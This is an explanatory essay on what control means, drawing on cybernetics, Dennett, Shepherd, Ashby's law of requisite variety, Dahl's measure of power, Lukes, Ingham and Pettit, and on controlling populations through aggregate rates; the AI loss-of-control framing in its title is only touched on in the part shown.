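# What it means to control another species, a person or a powerful system, and whether AI could control humans

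## What does it take for one thing to control another?

To control something is to have an aim and be able to bring that thing's condition into line with that aim. Engineers, biologists, army officers, managers and philosophers all use the word, but not always in the same sense. People say that a thermostat controls a room's temperature, that farmers control their herds, that some parasites control their hosts and, increasingly, that artificial intelligence (AI) might come to control humans. The last claim is hard to judge without knowing what the speaker means by control.

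Influence is any causal effect of one party on another, whether or not it serves the first party's aims. Control is influence that reliably brings a chosen variable to the state the controller aims at, despite disturbances. The variable might be a temperature, the size of a herd or a person's vote. A disturbance is anything else that would push the variable away from that state, such as a cold night or a rival's campaign.

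Much of this vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the study of communication and feedback in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener launched in 1948. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) trace military and managerial ideas of control back to cybernetics in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They also complain, with some justification, that writers who warn about losing control to AI seldom define control.

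### The feedback loop

If the occupants of an office want the temperature within two degrees of 20°C, that range is the goal. A controller's goal can be a single point or a region, and the controller may have to reach it or stay out of it. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), which treats legal and social regulation as a form of control, reduces every regulating mechanism to these two features, a target and a direction.

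A thermostat runs the heating when its sensor reads below 18°C, runs the cooling above 22°C, and does nothing in between. If the sensor reads 17.5°C, the heating runs and the air warms. The next reading reflects that warming, along with everything else that has happened in the room since, and the thermostat applies the same rule again. Each result feeds into the next decision, and this feedback is how the thermostat corrects the temperature. Chin and colleagues call the three working parts sensing, decision-making and intervention, and stress that they have to run as a loop because the surroundings keep changing.

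If somebody opens a window in January, the thermostat registers the falling temperature and runs the heating for longer, even though it has no information about windows. The same rule copes with a crowd of visitors or a sunny afternoon, because a feedback device can reduce an error without any record of what caused it. It does need the right connection between action and error. If the wires are crossed so that a cold reading starts the cooling, all three parts still work, but the loop drives the room away from 20. Chin and colleagues cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. A thermostat's model is minimal, consisting of the single fact, built into its wiring, that a heater warms the room.

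A rider uses the same loop to control a horse. She wants to reach a village by the path through a wood. When she sees the horse drifting left towards some clover, she takes up the right rein, presses with her left leg and watches what happens. She eases off if the horse straightens and presses harder if it keeps drifting.

The rider controls the horse's route, but the horse's own nervous system controls which fibres contract in its shoulder. *Book Review* (2017), an essay on William Powers's theory of behaviour, describes a hierarchy of control systems in a human driver, from wanting to go faster down to tensing the muscles that press the accelerator. At the lowest level, sensors in the tendons measure muscle tension and the spinal cord computes the correction. According to the essay, this level is fairly standard physiology, while Powers's higher levels are more speculative. A horse has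 the same low-level system, so the rider and the horse's nervous system control different variables in the same body.

The rider also affects the horse's mood, since rough handling makes a horse anxious. But if she cannot reliably calm an anxious horse when she wants to, she influences its mood without controlling it.

### Causing without controlling

A marksman who fires at a moving boat is the main cause of the bullet's flight, but the bullet can't correct its course after it leaves the barrel. If a gust carries it a metre to the left, it doesn't adjust, and if the boat turns, the bullet still flies to where the boat would have been. A guided missile fired at the same boat has a seeker that detects the boat's position and fins that move when the missile is off target, so it steers back towards the boat if something pushes it off course.

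Daniel Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses ballistic trajectories and remote control to argue that causation and control are different things. The flight of a missile steered toward a boat is as fully caused as the flight of a bullet, and if physics is deterministic, both were settled in advance. The difference is that the missile would have turned the other way if the boat had. Dennett therefore holds that self-control does not depend on whether the world is deterministic.

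A good marksman can control where a bullet lands without being able to steer it in flight. He reads the wind before firing and adjusts his aim to allow for it, which engineers call feedforward. This works as long as he can detect the disturbances beforehand. He also corrects from one shot to the next, but he cannot respond to a gust that arrives after he has pulled the trigger. In general, then, control requires the action to vary with the disturbance in the way that keeps the result on target. Feedback is the most robust way to meet this requirement, because it also works on disturbances that nobody foresaw.

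### Three definitions

Dennett's definition in *Elbow Room* (1984) is that A controls B when A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants.

The most important word in Dennett's definition is "whichever". Suppose the horse insists on going home late in the day, and the rider is cold and wants to go home too. They arrive where she wanted to be, but by Dennett's definition she did not control the horse's route, because she could not have taken it anywhere else. The definition requires control only over the horse's normal states, so a rider can control a horse without being able to make it fly.

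Read strictly, though, the definition implies that almost no one controls anything as complicated as an animal. A horse's normal states include being asleep, hungry or content, and no rider can produce each of these at will. In the 2019 lecture, Dennett holds that each degree of freedom, or independent way in which a thing can vary, needs its own control, and that any without one is out of control. This suggests reading "She controls the horse" as shorthand for a list, possibly a short one, of the variables she controls. Some riders also control a horse better than others, and the definition still doesn't allow for such differences of degree, since A either can drive B into the wanted state or cannot.

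*The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) starts with a case of success without control. Frankie, a hopeless batter, has just seen a film about believing in oneself. He shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings wildly and hits one. His intention causes exactly the result it specifies, but he lacks the ability to do it again, or to have done it if the ball had come in an inch higher or one mile per hour faster.

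Shepherd measures an agent's degree of control by holding the agent's intention fixed, varying the circumstances over a large and well-chosen set of possible cases, and counting how often the agent succeeds. The success rate depends on how exact a success is required. In his example, Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on the standard, and Shepherd denies that there is any further fact about Bill's "total" control.

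The rider fits Shepherd's scheme well enough, although Shepherd writes mainly about agents carrying out their own intentions, and the rider's intention also involves the horse's movements. Suppose, with invented figures, that she sets out for the village 100 times, in all weathers, with the horse sometimes fresh and sometimes tired. She keeps it on the path throughout 60 of the trips and reaches the village by some route on 90, so she has more control over the destination than over the path.

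The success rate depends on who picks the circumstances. A beginner on a placid horse in a fenced school might succeed 95 times in 100, and the same pair on a busy road 30 times. Shepherd accepts this, but requires that the set of circumstances be large and that the agent's powers stay fixed across it in some principled way. Someone still has to choose the circumstances, but the choice is at least explicit, whereas a bare claim of control usually leaves it unstated.

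Chin and colleagues define a party as being in control if it can choose goals within its plausible reach and then dependably attain them, provided that the result was not "a foregone conclusion" anyway. The definition is broad because they built it to ask how humanity could lose control as AI spreads. Under this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, even if everyone wants the sun to rise and it always does, because it would rise whatever anyone did. Winning a fair lottery once does not count as control either.

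On this account, being in control takes four things: the capacity to set goals and change them when they fail, a working loop, enough capacity to counter disturbances, and parts that do not work against each other. The first is new, since neither Dennett's definition nor Shepherd's measure covers whether the controller chose its goal or can revise it. A rider who has to follow a route the riding school has set may steer perfectly, but on this view the rider is in control only at a low level, while the school is in control at a higher one.

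The definition has a drawback, which Chin and colleagues openly accept. It describes being *in control* without specifying what is controlled. If all that matters is that the rider gets to the village, she is just as much in control on a bicycle. For one thing to control another, the second must also be among the means by which the first achieves its goal, or its condition must itself be the goal.

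Definitions of control disagree about whether a thermostat controls anything. Shepherd's measure requires an intention that represents the agent's goal, and a thermostat has none. For Chin and colleagues, the thermostat is a *system*, the means to a goal, and the people who chose 20°C are the *entity* in control. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* counts the thermostat as a control system, whose goal came from outside, through design or a selection process such as evolution, and reserves the word "agent" for things that generate their own goals. This last usage seems the most useful, because it allows that a thing with a built-in goal can control a variable, and treats choosing the goal as a further ability that a controller may or may not have.

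Some writers doubt that the word "control" applies to people and societies at all. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 paper by Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can only perturb a social system, never command it. They recommend "attunement", which means watching how the system works and shaping its conditions. One reply is that attunement is control under another name. A delivery company, for example, gets parcels delivered on time by setting routes, rules and bonuses, without directing its drivers' every movement. This is control if the parcels arrive on time under varied conditions because of what the company does. Where shaping the conditions has effects that nobody can predict or correct, the sceptics are right, and "influence" is the better word.

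### Requisite variety

A control loop with no faults can still fail because it has too few possible actions. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, stated this limit precisely as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" here means the number of distinct possibilities.

The set-up resembles a game. The world picks a disturbance, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and the two together fix an outcome. In Ashby's basic case, if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, two different outcomes follow. Any one response can then produce a particular outcome from at most one disturbance. With 3 responses, at most 3 disturbances can end in that outcome. If there are 12 disturbances, the regulator cannot squeeze them into fewer than 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. In general, for *D* disturbances,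 *R* responses and *O* outcomes,

*O* ≥ *D* / *R*, or in logarithms, log *O* ≥ log *D* − log *R*.

Doubling the number of responses can at best halve the number of outcomes.

The horse makes this concrete. Something startles it in an open field, and it spins round to face one of twelve directions, numbered like a clock with 12 as north. The rider has only three responses. She can leave the horse as it is, turn it four hours anticlockwise, or turn it four hours clockwise. The best she can do looks like this:

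| Final heading | Starting heading if she leaves it | Starting heading if she turns it anticlockwise | Starting heading if she turns it clockwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

All twelve starting headings appear once, and four final headings remain. However she chooses among the three responses, she cannot reduce the number of final headings to three.

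The rider also has to be able to tell which way the horse is facing. If she is blindfolded, she can only give the same response every time, which leaves twelve possible headings, however many turns she knows. The limit also assumes that her surroundings don't help her. In a narrow lane, the hedges might bring several different starts back to the same heading without any action from her, and if each response can merge up to *k* disturbances in this way, the limit drops to *D* / (*kR*). Insulation helps a thermostat in a similar way. The law sets only a minimum for variety, and meeting it doesn't guarantee control. A rider with twelve different whistles has no control if the horse ignores them all.

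The variety a controller needs also depends on how exact the target is. If only due north will do, the rider needs twelve responses to succeed from every start. If anything from north round to east is good enough (12, 1, 2 or 3), her three responses are enough. If any heading in one half of the compass is acceptable, she needs only two, which are leaving the horse alone and turning it right round. With *G* acceptable outcomes, the requirement is *R* ≥ *D* / *G*. If all twelve headings count as success, one response is enough, namely doing nothing. There is then nothing left to control, and the result is a foregone conclusion in Chin and colleagues' sense.

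Chin and colleagues extend the idea beyond counting to include the size and frequency of disturbances. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year can't keep up with how often the temperature changes. The researchers also distinguish what a system could do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. A powerful boiler whose settings never let it run at full power has less effective than intrinsic variety, as does a rider who is strong enough to stop a bolting horse but freezes when it bolts.

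This helps explain why the rider does well to leave the horse's muscles alone. Every stone and root on the path disturbs the horse's footing, and there are thousands of them. To respond to each one herself, the rider would need thousands of responses, each made in a fraction of a second. The horse handles them instead. She gives it coarse targets, a heading and a pace, and saves her few responses for disturbances that threaten those. tsvibt (2022), writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, calls this goal delegation, in which one element controls an outcome by making it the target of another element's control. Leaving the footing to the horse makes it feasible for her to control the ride as a whole, but it also makes her dependent on the horse's skill.

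### What to ask of a claim of control

The first question is which party is in control, since both may be active when only one makes the difference. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) sets out a test for the mental states behind human actions, and it also applies to the rider. She passes if the horse would not have turned without her signal, and would still have turned if she had signalled in slightly different circumstances. The first condition fails if the horse was going home anyway, and the second fails if it turned by coincidence when she touched the rein.

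The next thing to specify is the variable being controlled, at the right level of detail. The same paper argues that highly specific brain states are too fine-grained to explain what people do, and that intentions are at the right level. For a rider controlling a horse, "the route" is a sensible variable, while "the horse" is too vague to assess. "The tension in the left shoulder at noon" is too specific, since the rider doesn't control it and doesn't need to.

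Control also has a range, which includes both the states the controller can bring about and the conditions under which it can do so. A rider who can make a horse go faster but never slower controls its speed in only one direction, and being able to slow it matters more for safety. A heating system that can hold the indoor temperature at 20°C when it is minus 10 outside may be unable to control it at minus 25.

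The thing being controlled may push back. Shepherd distinguishes difficult circumstances from interfering motivation, meaning desires or fears that tend to undermine the agent's intention. His example is the basketball player Michael Jordan, who scored 38 points in a 1997 NBA Finals game while ill with flu. In riding, the competing desire usually belongs to the horse, but it need not defeat the rider. In *Behavioral Control*, a computer demonstration, the user plays a sheepdog and steers a stray sheep. The sheep has its own aim, a preferred distance between the dog and a shoot of grass, and the program scores how well each of them controlled. Both can score well if their aims are compatible. tsvibt describes a case of conflicting aims, in which a window air conditioner runs in a room whose thermostat is set to 90°F. The room still gets hot, though the furnace has to work harder to heat it.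 The air conditioner measurably affects the furnace but has almost no control over the temperature.

Finally, control requires reliability, and one success is little evidence of it. Shepherd compares two basketball shots by a player who means to drop the ball cleanly through the hoop. One hits the back of the rim and falls in off a freak bounce. The other comes closer to a clean shot but rolls out. He holds that the second shows more control, even though it missed. For a rider, the evidence would be a record of many outings, including days when the horse wanted the clover, showing how far it strayed from the path each time.

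## How does control differ from influence and power?

One party can have a large and dependable effect on another without controlling it. An essay on the philosopher Philip Pettit, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, gives the example of a man who stands in the middle of a road and waves his arms. He influences the traffic because he distracts the drivers and changes how they drive. But he can't direct it unless the drivers read his gestures as signals and accept his authority to give them. If he is a police officer, they do both, and he can use the same gestures to send the cars left or right.

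### Influence that fits an aim

Pettit argued in 2008 that influence counts as control only when it tends towards an effect that fits the controller's aims. In one of his cases, a thermostat works at random. Turning the dial changes the temperature, but someone who wants a warmer room is as likely to get a colder one. In another case, a person always does the opposite of what someone else wants. This influence is regular, but it never serves the aims of the person who has it.

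The contrary person is much closer to being under control than the random thermostat is. If a father notices that his son always does the reverse of what he asks, he can get the lawn mown by telling the boy not to mow it. As long as the boy doesn't catch on, the father controls whether the lawn gets mown. The son still follows the same rule, and only the father's knowledge of it has changed. Studying the random thermostat wouldn't give him this kind of control, because it has no pattern to exploit.

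Pettit is mainly interested in democracy, where the distinction has practical consequences. According to the IEET essay, politicians may react to voters' claims without moving decisions towards anything the voters want. If a government dropped a policy whenever a large crowd protested but chose the replacement at random, the public would have plenty of influence over it but hardly any control.

### Dahl's measure of power

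In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a way to quantify one party's effect on another. He uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, though he grants that other purposes require separating them. He starts from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if every driver complies, because they would do so anyway.

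The measure, which Dahl calls *M*, is a difference between two probabilities:

*M* = P(B does *x*, given that A acts) − P(B does *x*, given that A does not act).

Suppose a son mows the lawn on 40% of Saturdays when his father doesn't ask him to, and on 90% when he does. Asking gives the father a power of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 over the mowing. The man on the street corner has a power of 1 − 1 = 0. In one of Dahl's examples, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl leaves the chance at 1%, but a threat to fail him raises it to 99%. Dahl's power over Jones's reading is therefore zero if he only asks and 0.98 if he threatens.

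Dahl's measure of A's power over B runs from 1, when A always gets B to do something B would otherwise never do, down to −1. He illustrates the negative end with a son who would otherwise stay home, but who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Dahl calls this negative power, and concedes that people don't ordinarily think of it as power.

Dahl adds two simple but useful conditions. A and B must be connected, and A's action must come before B's response. He imagines a company president whose staff comply with every new policy as soon as he announces it. Investigators then find that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him first.

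A value of *M* also applies only to a particular act and a particular response, and Dahl sees no general way to add these values up. In his example, he can get ten students to a Friday afternoon exam they would rather skip, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thinks no one can say who has more power without first deciding to treat the two groups and the two responses as comparable.

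*M* does not measure control by itself, as the random thermostat shows. Dahl confines power to relations among people, but the same arithmetic works for a thermostat. In a room whose temperature would stay the same if nobody touched the dial, turning the dial up warms the room half the time and leaving it alone never does, so *M* for warming the room is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The thermostat gets the same score as the father, although nobody can steer it.

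Dahl is explicit that *M* does not depend on what A intends. If an investor sells her shares to pay for a house, and thousands of people who follow her trades sell theirs, she has power over them by this measure, even if she never thought about them.

A variant that Dahl devised for ranking United States senators comes closer to control. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the Senate passes a measure when a given senator works for it, *p*₂ the probability when he works against it, and *p*₃ the probability when he does nothing. His support adds *p*₁ − *p*₃ and his opposition takes away *p*₃ − *p*₂. The sum of the two is

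*M\** = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

The middle term drops out, leaving a comparison between wanting a result and wanting its opposite. With the random thermostat, the room warms half the time whether somebody turns the dial up or down, so *M\** = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The son who always does the opposite gives his father an *M\** of −1, because the result depends completely on the father's aim but is always the opposite of it. A high score means that the result goes with the aim in both directions, which is close to what Dennett's definition requires with the word "whichever".

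Even *M\** can mislead when a researcher has to estimate it from records. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 senators on their influence over foreign policy and over tax and economic policy between 1946 and 1954. Nobody had recorded what the senators did behind the scenes, so the researchers treated each senator's final vote as a sign of the position he had worked for. This creates what Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. If a senator takes no position beforehand, always guesses correctly which way the majority will go and votes with it, every bill he supports will pass and every bill he opposes will fail. His *M\** will be a perfect 1, even though he has changed no outcome.

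*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares Dahl's measure with the idea that a party has control to the degree that its own action can narrow the range of outcomes. This idea fits Ashby's law well, since a rider with three responses can cut twelve possible headings to four. But it doesn't account for whether the party wanted the outcomes that remain. Someone who jams a heater permanently on narrows the range of temperatures in the room, but leaves it uncomfortably hot.

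### Agendas and wants

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to Dahl's approach in their 1962 essay "Two Faces of Power" because a record of votes covers only the questions that somebody put to a vote. A textbook chapter from Salt Lake Community College notes that Dahl's kind of power is easy to study because it shows up in observable outcomes, and that for the same reason a researcher who studies only that kind will concentrate on the obvious.

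The following year, Bachrach and Baratz, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, developed the idea of the "nondecision", which means limiting political decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. For example, a town council might never discuss the smoke from the chimneys of the town's largest employer because everyone assumes the company would leave if it did. A researcher who studied only the council's votes would find none on smoke and conclude that the company had no power over the matter. Dahl's formula could in principle handle the case. The response *x* would be "a councillor raises the smoke", and the researcher would compare how likely that is with and without the threat of the company leaving. But nothing in the council's minutes would prompt anyone to make the comparison.

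*Nondecisions and Power (1975)* objects that the term "nondecision" covers both those that somebody brings about by covert control and those that come from a general bias in how a community works. This objection is right for the present question. If the company's manager has quietly warned the mayor, the company wants silence and has acted to get it, so it may well control the agenda. If nobody at the company has ever thought about the council, its presence in the town still affects what councillors dare to raise, but no one is controlling the agenda. In an intermediate case, the company has said nothing but would issue a threat as soon as a councillor mentioned smoke.

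The sociologist Steven Lukes added a third kind of power, shaping what people want. The website Social Theory Applied describes the three positions as the one-, two- and three-dimensional views of power, in a debate that C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite* set off in 1956. The third dimension is the hardest to capture with Dahl's measure. Suppose the company has spent twenty years persuading the townspeople that the smoke is harmless, and they now believe it. This year the chance that a given resident keeps quiet about the smoke is 95% whether or not the company does anything. *M* is therefore zero for anything the company does this year, because its earlier efforts worked.

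It is hard to tell when this has happened, because a town that has good reasons to like its main employer looks, from the outside, a lot like one that the employer has fooled. Lukes (2012), in an encyclopedia entry on power, describes the problem as finding out whether a consensus comes from the "power to mislead", which gets people to support leaders and policies that work against their interests. He notes that mainstream economists avoid the problem by taking preferences as given, and that some sociologists do much the same when they find people agreeing on values. He says Marxist thinkers have faced it most directly.

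Power in Lukes's sense also includes more than control does. Schools, advertising and custom shape what people want, often without anyone aiming at the result. To show that the company controlled the residents' opinions, a critic would need evidence that it could have shaped those opinions differently if it had wanted to, not just that they suit it.

### Control that nobody exercises

A party can have control without doing anything. In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, the political theorist Sean Ingham (2016) describes an autocrat who appoints the head of the central bank and can dismiss him at will. The banker fears for his job, so he adopts whatever monetary policy he thinks the autocrat wants. But monetary policy bores the autocrat, who knows little about it and has no view on most of the decisions the bank faces. Ingham argues that the autocrat still controls monetary policy,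 because the banker would adopt any policy the autocrat came to want.

Ingham is arguing against the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who denied that the people rule in a democracy, partly because ordinary citizens have no definite opinion on most policies. Ingham replies that a public with no opinion can control a government, just as an autocrat with no opinion can control a bank. This requires that officials would follow the majority's view if it had one, and the fear of losing the next election may be enough to ensure that they would.

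The argument depends on the difference between having control and exercising it. The autocrat can't exercise control over interest rates without a view about them, because the banker would have nothing to aim at. But it would be odd to say that the autocrat gains control when he forms a view and loses that control when he stops thinking about rates. Ingham borrows Pettit's image of a rider who lets the horse go where it wants but could turn it at any time.

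Pettit (2024), in the handout for a keynote lecture, draws a similar distinction for citizens, saying that they can control what a government does in a hands-on or an arm's-length way, and on an active or a standby basis. A rider who steers at every bend has active control of the route, while one who leaves the reins slack but would pick them up if the horse strayed from the path has standby control. Ingham's autocrat is further from active control than the second rider, since he has no course in mind.

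Without some limit, this way of thinking would attribute control to too many things. A river shapes the land around it, and if rivers had wishes, the land might conform to them. Ingham therefore requires that the controller be capable, in the actual world, of having a will about the matter. The bored autocrat meets this requirement because he could start caring about interest rates tomorrow. A river does not, and neither does the autocrat while he is in a coma.

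The dependence on the autocrat's will must also be real. If the banker had a fixed term and could safely ignore the autocrat, the autocrat would lose control, but interest rates might look the same for years. Evidence of unexercised control therefore has to come from the arrangements, such as who can dismiss whom and who would find out, rather than from a record of what happened. Pettit's handout lists central banks among the relatively independent bodies of a democracy with several centres of power. Citizens are not supposed to be able to dictate interest rates to such a bank, but they keep more distant control if they can amend the constitution that sets it up.

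### When someone else shapes the controller's views

Schumpeter's second argument was that political elites manufacture the opinions that citizens do have. Ingham answers it with the same autocrat, who now asks an adviser how a proposed policy would affect unemployment. The adviser can convince the autocrat of anything. Does the autocrat still control whether the policy goes ahead?

Ingham says the autocrat still controls the policy even if the adviser shaped what he wants, because whether the policy happens still depends on whether he wants it. The adviser's behaviour supports this, since he would have no reason to try to influence the autocrat if someone else made the decision.

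The autocrat wanted low unemployment, however, and an adviser who can mislead him about the effects of policies can deprive him of control over that. Ingham compares him to an investor who knows nothing about finance and follows a self-serving adviser, and who therefore no longer controls when he can retire, even though he still has complete control of his portfolio.

The adviser may have a still stronger hold. Suppose the autocrat would want any policy the adviser wanted him to want. Ingham says the adviser then controls the policy *through* the autocrat, and both of them have control of it. He accepts that in this case the adviser, not the autocrat, is the real ruler. The definition Chin and colleagues favour gives a similar result for a different reason. It counts choosing goals as part of being in control, so an autocrat who can no longer choose his own goals lacks a large part of it.

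So the autocrat still controls the policy, but this matters much less than whether the adviser has such complete control over him or only some influence. The same is true of politicians and the public. Ingham discusses a US survey experiment that the political scientist John Bullock published in 2011. Republican respondents who read a fictitious claim that their party backed an expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, became more likely to support the expansion themselves. Party leaders can evidently influence their supporters' opinions.

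Ingham denies that this is control, and his explanation is persuasive. Supporters who know little about a bill may sensibly treat their party's position as information about its contents, but only while they believe the party is acting on its usual principles. If conservative leaders backed a massive expansion of welfare, many of their supporters would conclude that the party was no longer a good guide and stop following it. The leaders can sometimes shift opinion a little, but they can't move it wherever they like. The investor whose trades other people copy is in the same position. Her followers assume that she trades on her own judgement, and they would stop copying her if they found out that she was trading to influence them.

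Ingham also argues that rival parties tend to cancel out each other's hold on the public as a whole, and that if all the parties agreed on something unpopular, one of them could gain votes by opposing it. He offers this last point as a plausible conjecture. It holds only where parties really compete, so it gives no reason to expect the same in a country with one party or one source of news.

### Domination

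Ingham compares a public with no opinion on policy to a conservative billionaire who buys a newspaper and lets the editors do as they please. The billionaire still controls the coverage, and people have reason to worry because he might not stay indifferent. Ingham connects this worry to republican theories of freedom, such as Pettit's ("republican" refers to a tradition in political thought, not the American party). According to these theories, a slave whose kindly master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start at any time.

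Republican political theorists call the master's unchecked capacity to interfere with another person domination, whether or not he uses it. Domination often accompanies control. The autocrat who controls monetary policy also dominates the banker, because nothing stops him from dismissing the banker on a whim.

Domination and control can each occur without the other. A landlord who can evict a tenant whenever he likes dominates her, but he may have no control over how she votes, since a threat might only make her vote the other way or move out. A taxi passenger controls where the taxi goes without dominating the driver, who can refuse the fare and is protected by the law.

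Interference can also occur without domination. A man on his way to a party may give a friend his car keys and tell her not to return them if he has been drinking. When she refuses to hand them over, she is interfering with him, but on his own instructions, and he can end the arrangement the next morning. Her power over him is harmless because he has power over how she uses it. Dzoba explains in *Guarding Against Imperium* that Pettit introduced the idea of counter-control to account for this kind of interference.

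Pettit applies the same thought to the state, which constantly interferes with its citizens through taxes and laws. He argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that a state's power over its citizens is domination unless they control that power. On this view, citizens need more than influence over the government. A government that reacted to protests by drawing a new policy from a hat would still dominate them.

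### The claim that nobody can control a social system

All of this assumes that people and institutions can be controlled, which Watson and Brezovec deny. They argue that outsiders can only perturb a social system, based on the theory of autopoietic, or self-producing, systems, which they take from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and others. An outside event may prompt such a system to respond, but the system's own internal operations determine how. They compare politics to "turbulent ecologies" that are prone to sudden shifts, and they call control a fantasy.

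Chin and colleagues see the dispute as partly one of emphasis, since attunement works much as indirect control does. More importantly, they reply that without the word "control" we couldn't distinguish a party that can effectively steer a system from one that can't, and so couldn't say what people have lost when they lose control.

The reply seems right, and the central banker shows where the sceptical argument goes wrong. The autocrat has no direct access to the banker's mind. He can only make his wishes known, and the banker responds for his own reasons, chiefly that he wants to keep his job. The sceptics' premise is therefore true of the banker, but the autocrat still controls him, because the banker's reasons make his policy follow the autocrat's wishes. Party supporters also respond for their own reasons, but those reasons prevent the leaders from gaining control. Somebody can therefore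 control a system that responds by its own logic, but only if that logic makes the outcome follow what the controller wants.

| Kind of case | Example | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence without control | A man with no authority waves his arms at traffic | The drivers react to him, but they don't go where he wants |
| Control without interference | An autocrat has no view on monetary policy | The banker would adopt any policy the autocrat came to want |
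| Power without a goal | An investor sells her shares to buy a house, and her followers sell theirs | She changes what they do without aiming to, and they would stop following if she tried to steer them |

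## Can a population be controlled when its members are not?

Population control is control over a total, rate or average of a group, without control of each member. Ingham's autocrat can control his banker because he knows what the banker is afraid of. Nobody can control a swarm of flies or a city's traffic that way, because there are too many members to know and nobody can predict what any one of them will do tomorrow. The total may still be easy to control. A short calculation shows how this works and what can make it fail.

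### A million commuters

Suppose that a million people live along a railway, and that each of them takes the train on a given morning with probability 0.50. They choose independently, so what one of them does gives no clue about the others. On average, 500,000 travel. The usual measure of how far the count strays from its average is the standard deviation, which for *N* independent people who each act with probability *p* is

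√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 500.

On about 95 mornings in 100, the count falls within two standard deviations of the average, between 499,000 and 501,000. The railway then cuts its fares a little, and everyone's probability rises to 0.51. The average count goes up by 10,000, while the standard deviation stays at about 500. Chance alone almost never produces a jump of twenty standard deviations, so the managers would notice the change on the first morning.

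But hardly anyone behaves differently. Imagine that each person draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the train if it is below their probability of doing so. Before the fare cut, everyone who draws less than 0.50 travels, and after it, everyone who draws less than 0.51 does. The cut changes the behaviour only of people who draw a number between the two, one in a hundred. The managers can't tell which passengers are the extra ones, and their best guess about any one commuter is now right 51% of the time instead of 50%. By Dahl's measure, the railway's power over a single commuter is 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01.

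At least one person in a hundred must switch to produce this rise. If the cut also led some people to avoid the trains because they expected crowds, more people would switch, in both directions, and the count could be the same.

The railway can therefore control the count precisely, but only within a narrow range. If the managers can set any fare between the old one and the new one, they can aim for any count from 500,000 to 510,000 and usually get within 1,000 of it, but they can't get 600,000 people onto the trains.

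This precision depends on the commuters choosing independently. Suppose instead that any two commuters' choices have a correlation of 0.001, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same. A researcher would have to observe about four million separate pairs of commuters to detect so weak a link with any confidence. But a million people form almost 500 billion pairs, and the effect on the total is enormous. The standard deviation becomes

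√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × 0.001]) ≈ 500 × √1,001 ≈ 15,800.

Weather could easily cause a correlation of this size. If rain and sunshine move everyone's probability up and down together, typically by about 1.6 percentage points either side of 0.50, the correlation between any two commuters is 0.001. The fare cut still adds 10,000 passengers on average, but that is now less than two-thirds of a standard deviation of the daily total. If the managers compare one day at the new fare with one day at the old fare, the cheaper day will have fewer passengers about one time in three.

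A larger population wouldn't help much. Random variation shrinks relative to the total as the number of independent commuters grows, but with this correlation it soon stops shrinking, so a million commuters are only about as predictable, in proportion, as a thousand independent ones.

The fare cut influences the average as much as it did before, but the railway can no longer control a particular day's count. It can still control the average over a longer period, because over 100 days of unrelated weather the standard deviation of the daily average falls to about 1,580, which is small compared with a shift of 10,000. The railway could also read the forecast and change the fare each morning to compensate, which is feedforward. But if the fare can move people's probability of travelling by only one point in either direction, the weather will have a larger effect than the fare on slightly more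 than half of all days. Ashby's law applies here too, since the railway doesn't have enough different responses to match the disturbances.

### Causes of cases and causes of rates

A researcher who interviewed the commuters would probably learn that people who take the train live near a station or don't own a car, but she wouldn't discover the effect of the fare cut, because the cut applied to everyone.

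The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the same point about disease in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, a paper based on a 1984 lecture. He distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of the incidence rate, the rate at which new cases arise in a population. If a necessary cause affects everyone equally, comparing sick people with healthy ones reveals only what makes some people more susceptible. In Rose's account, doctors can address individual cases by finding and protecting people at high risk, or address the incidence rate by trying to change whatever sets it for everybody.

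Evidence that a population is being controlled therefore has to come from comparing whole populations, or the same population at different times. People who look only at their own choices may find no sign of influence, and 99 in 100 of the commuters would be right to conclude that there was none.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault drew a related distinction in lectures in 1976. According to the summary in the Collège de France's *We must defend the company*, disciplinary power works on the body, through surveillance and punitive institutions, while what he called "bio-power" works on the population and on life itself. A prison uses disciplinary power when it fixes when each inmate wakes, eats and exercises. A health ministry that cuts a town's death rate by cleaning its water uses bio-power, and it needn't know the name of anyone who drinks the water. A state can use both at once, for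 instance when it sets a target for the share of children vaccinated and fines parents whose child misses the appointment.

In his 1978 lectures, *Security, Territory, Population*, Foucault treats power as a set of mechanisms and procedures, not something a person possesses. He asks where power operates, how, between whom and with what effects. These questions are useful for examining claims of control, because the party that controls a person's body can be different from the party that controls a population's death rate. But bio-power, his term for power over biological life, covers more than control. A death rate may fall because a dozen offices act for different reasons, without any of them steering it.

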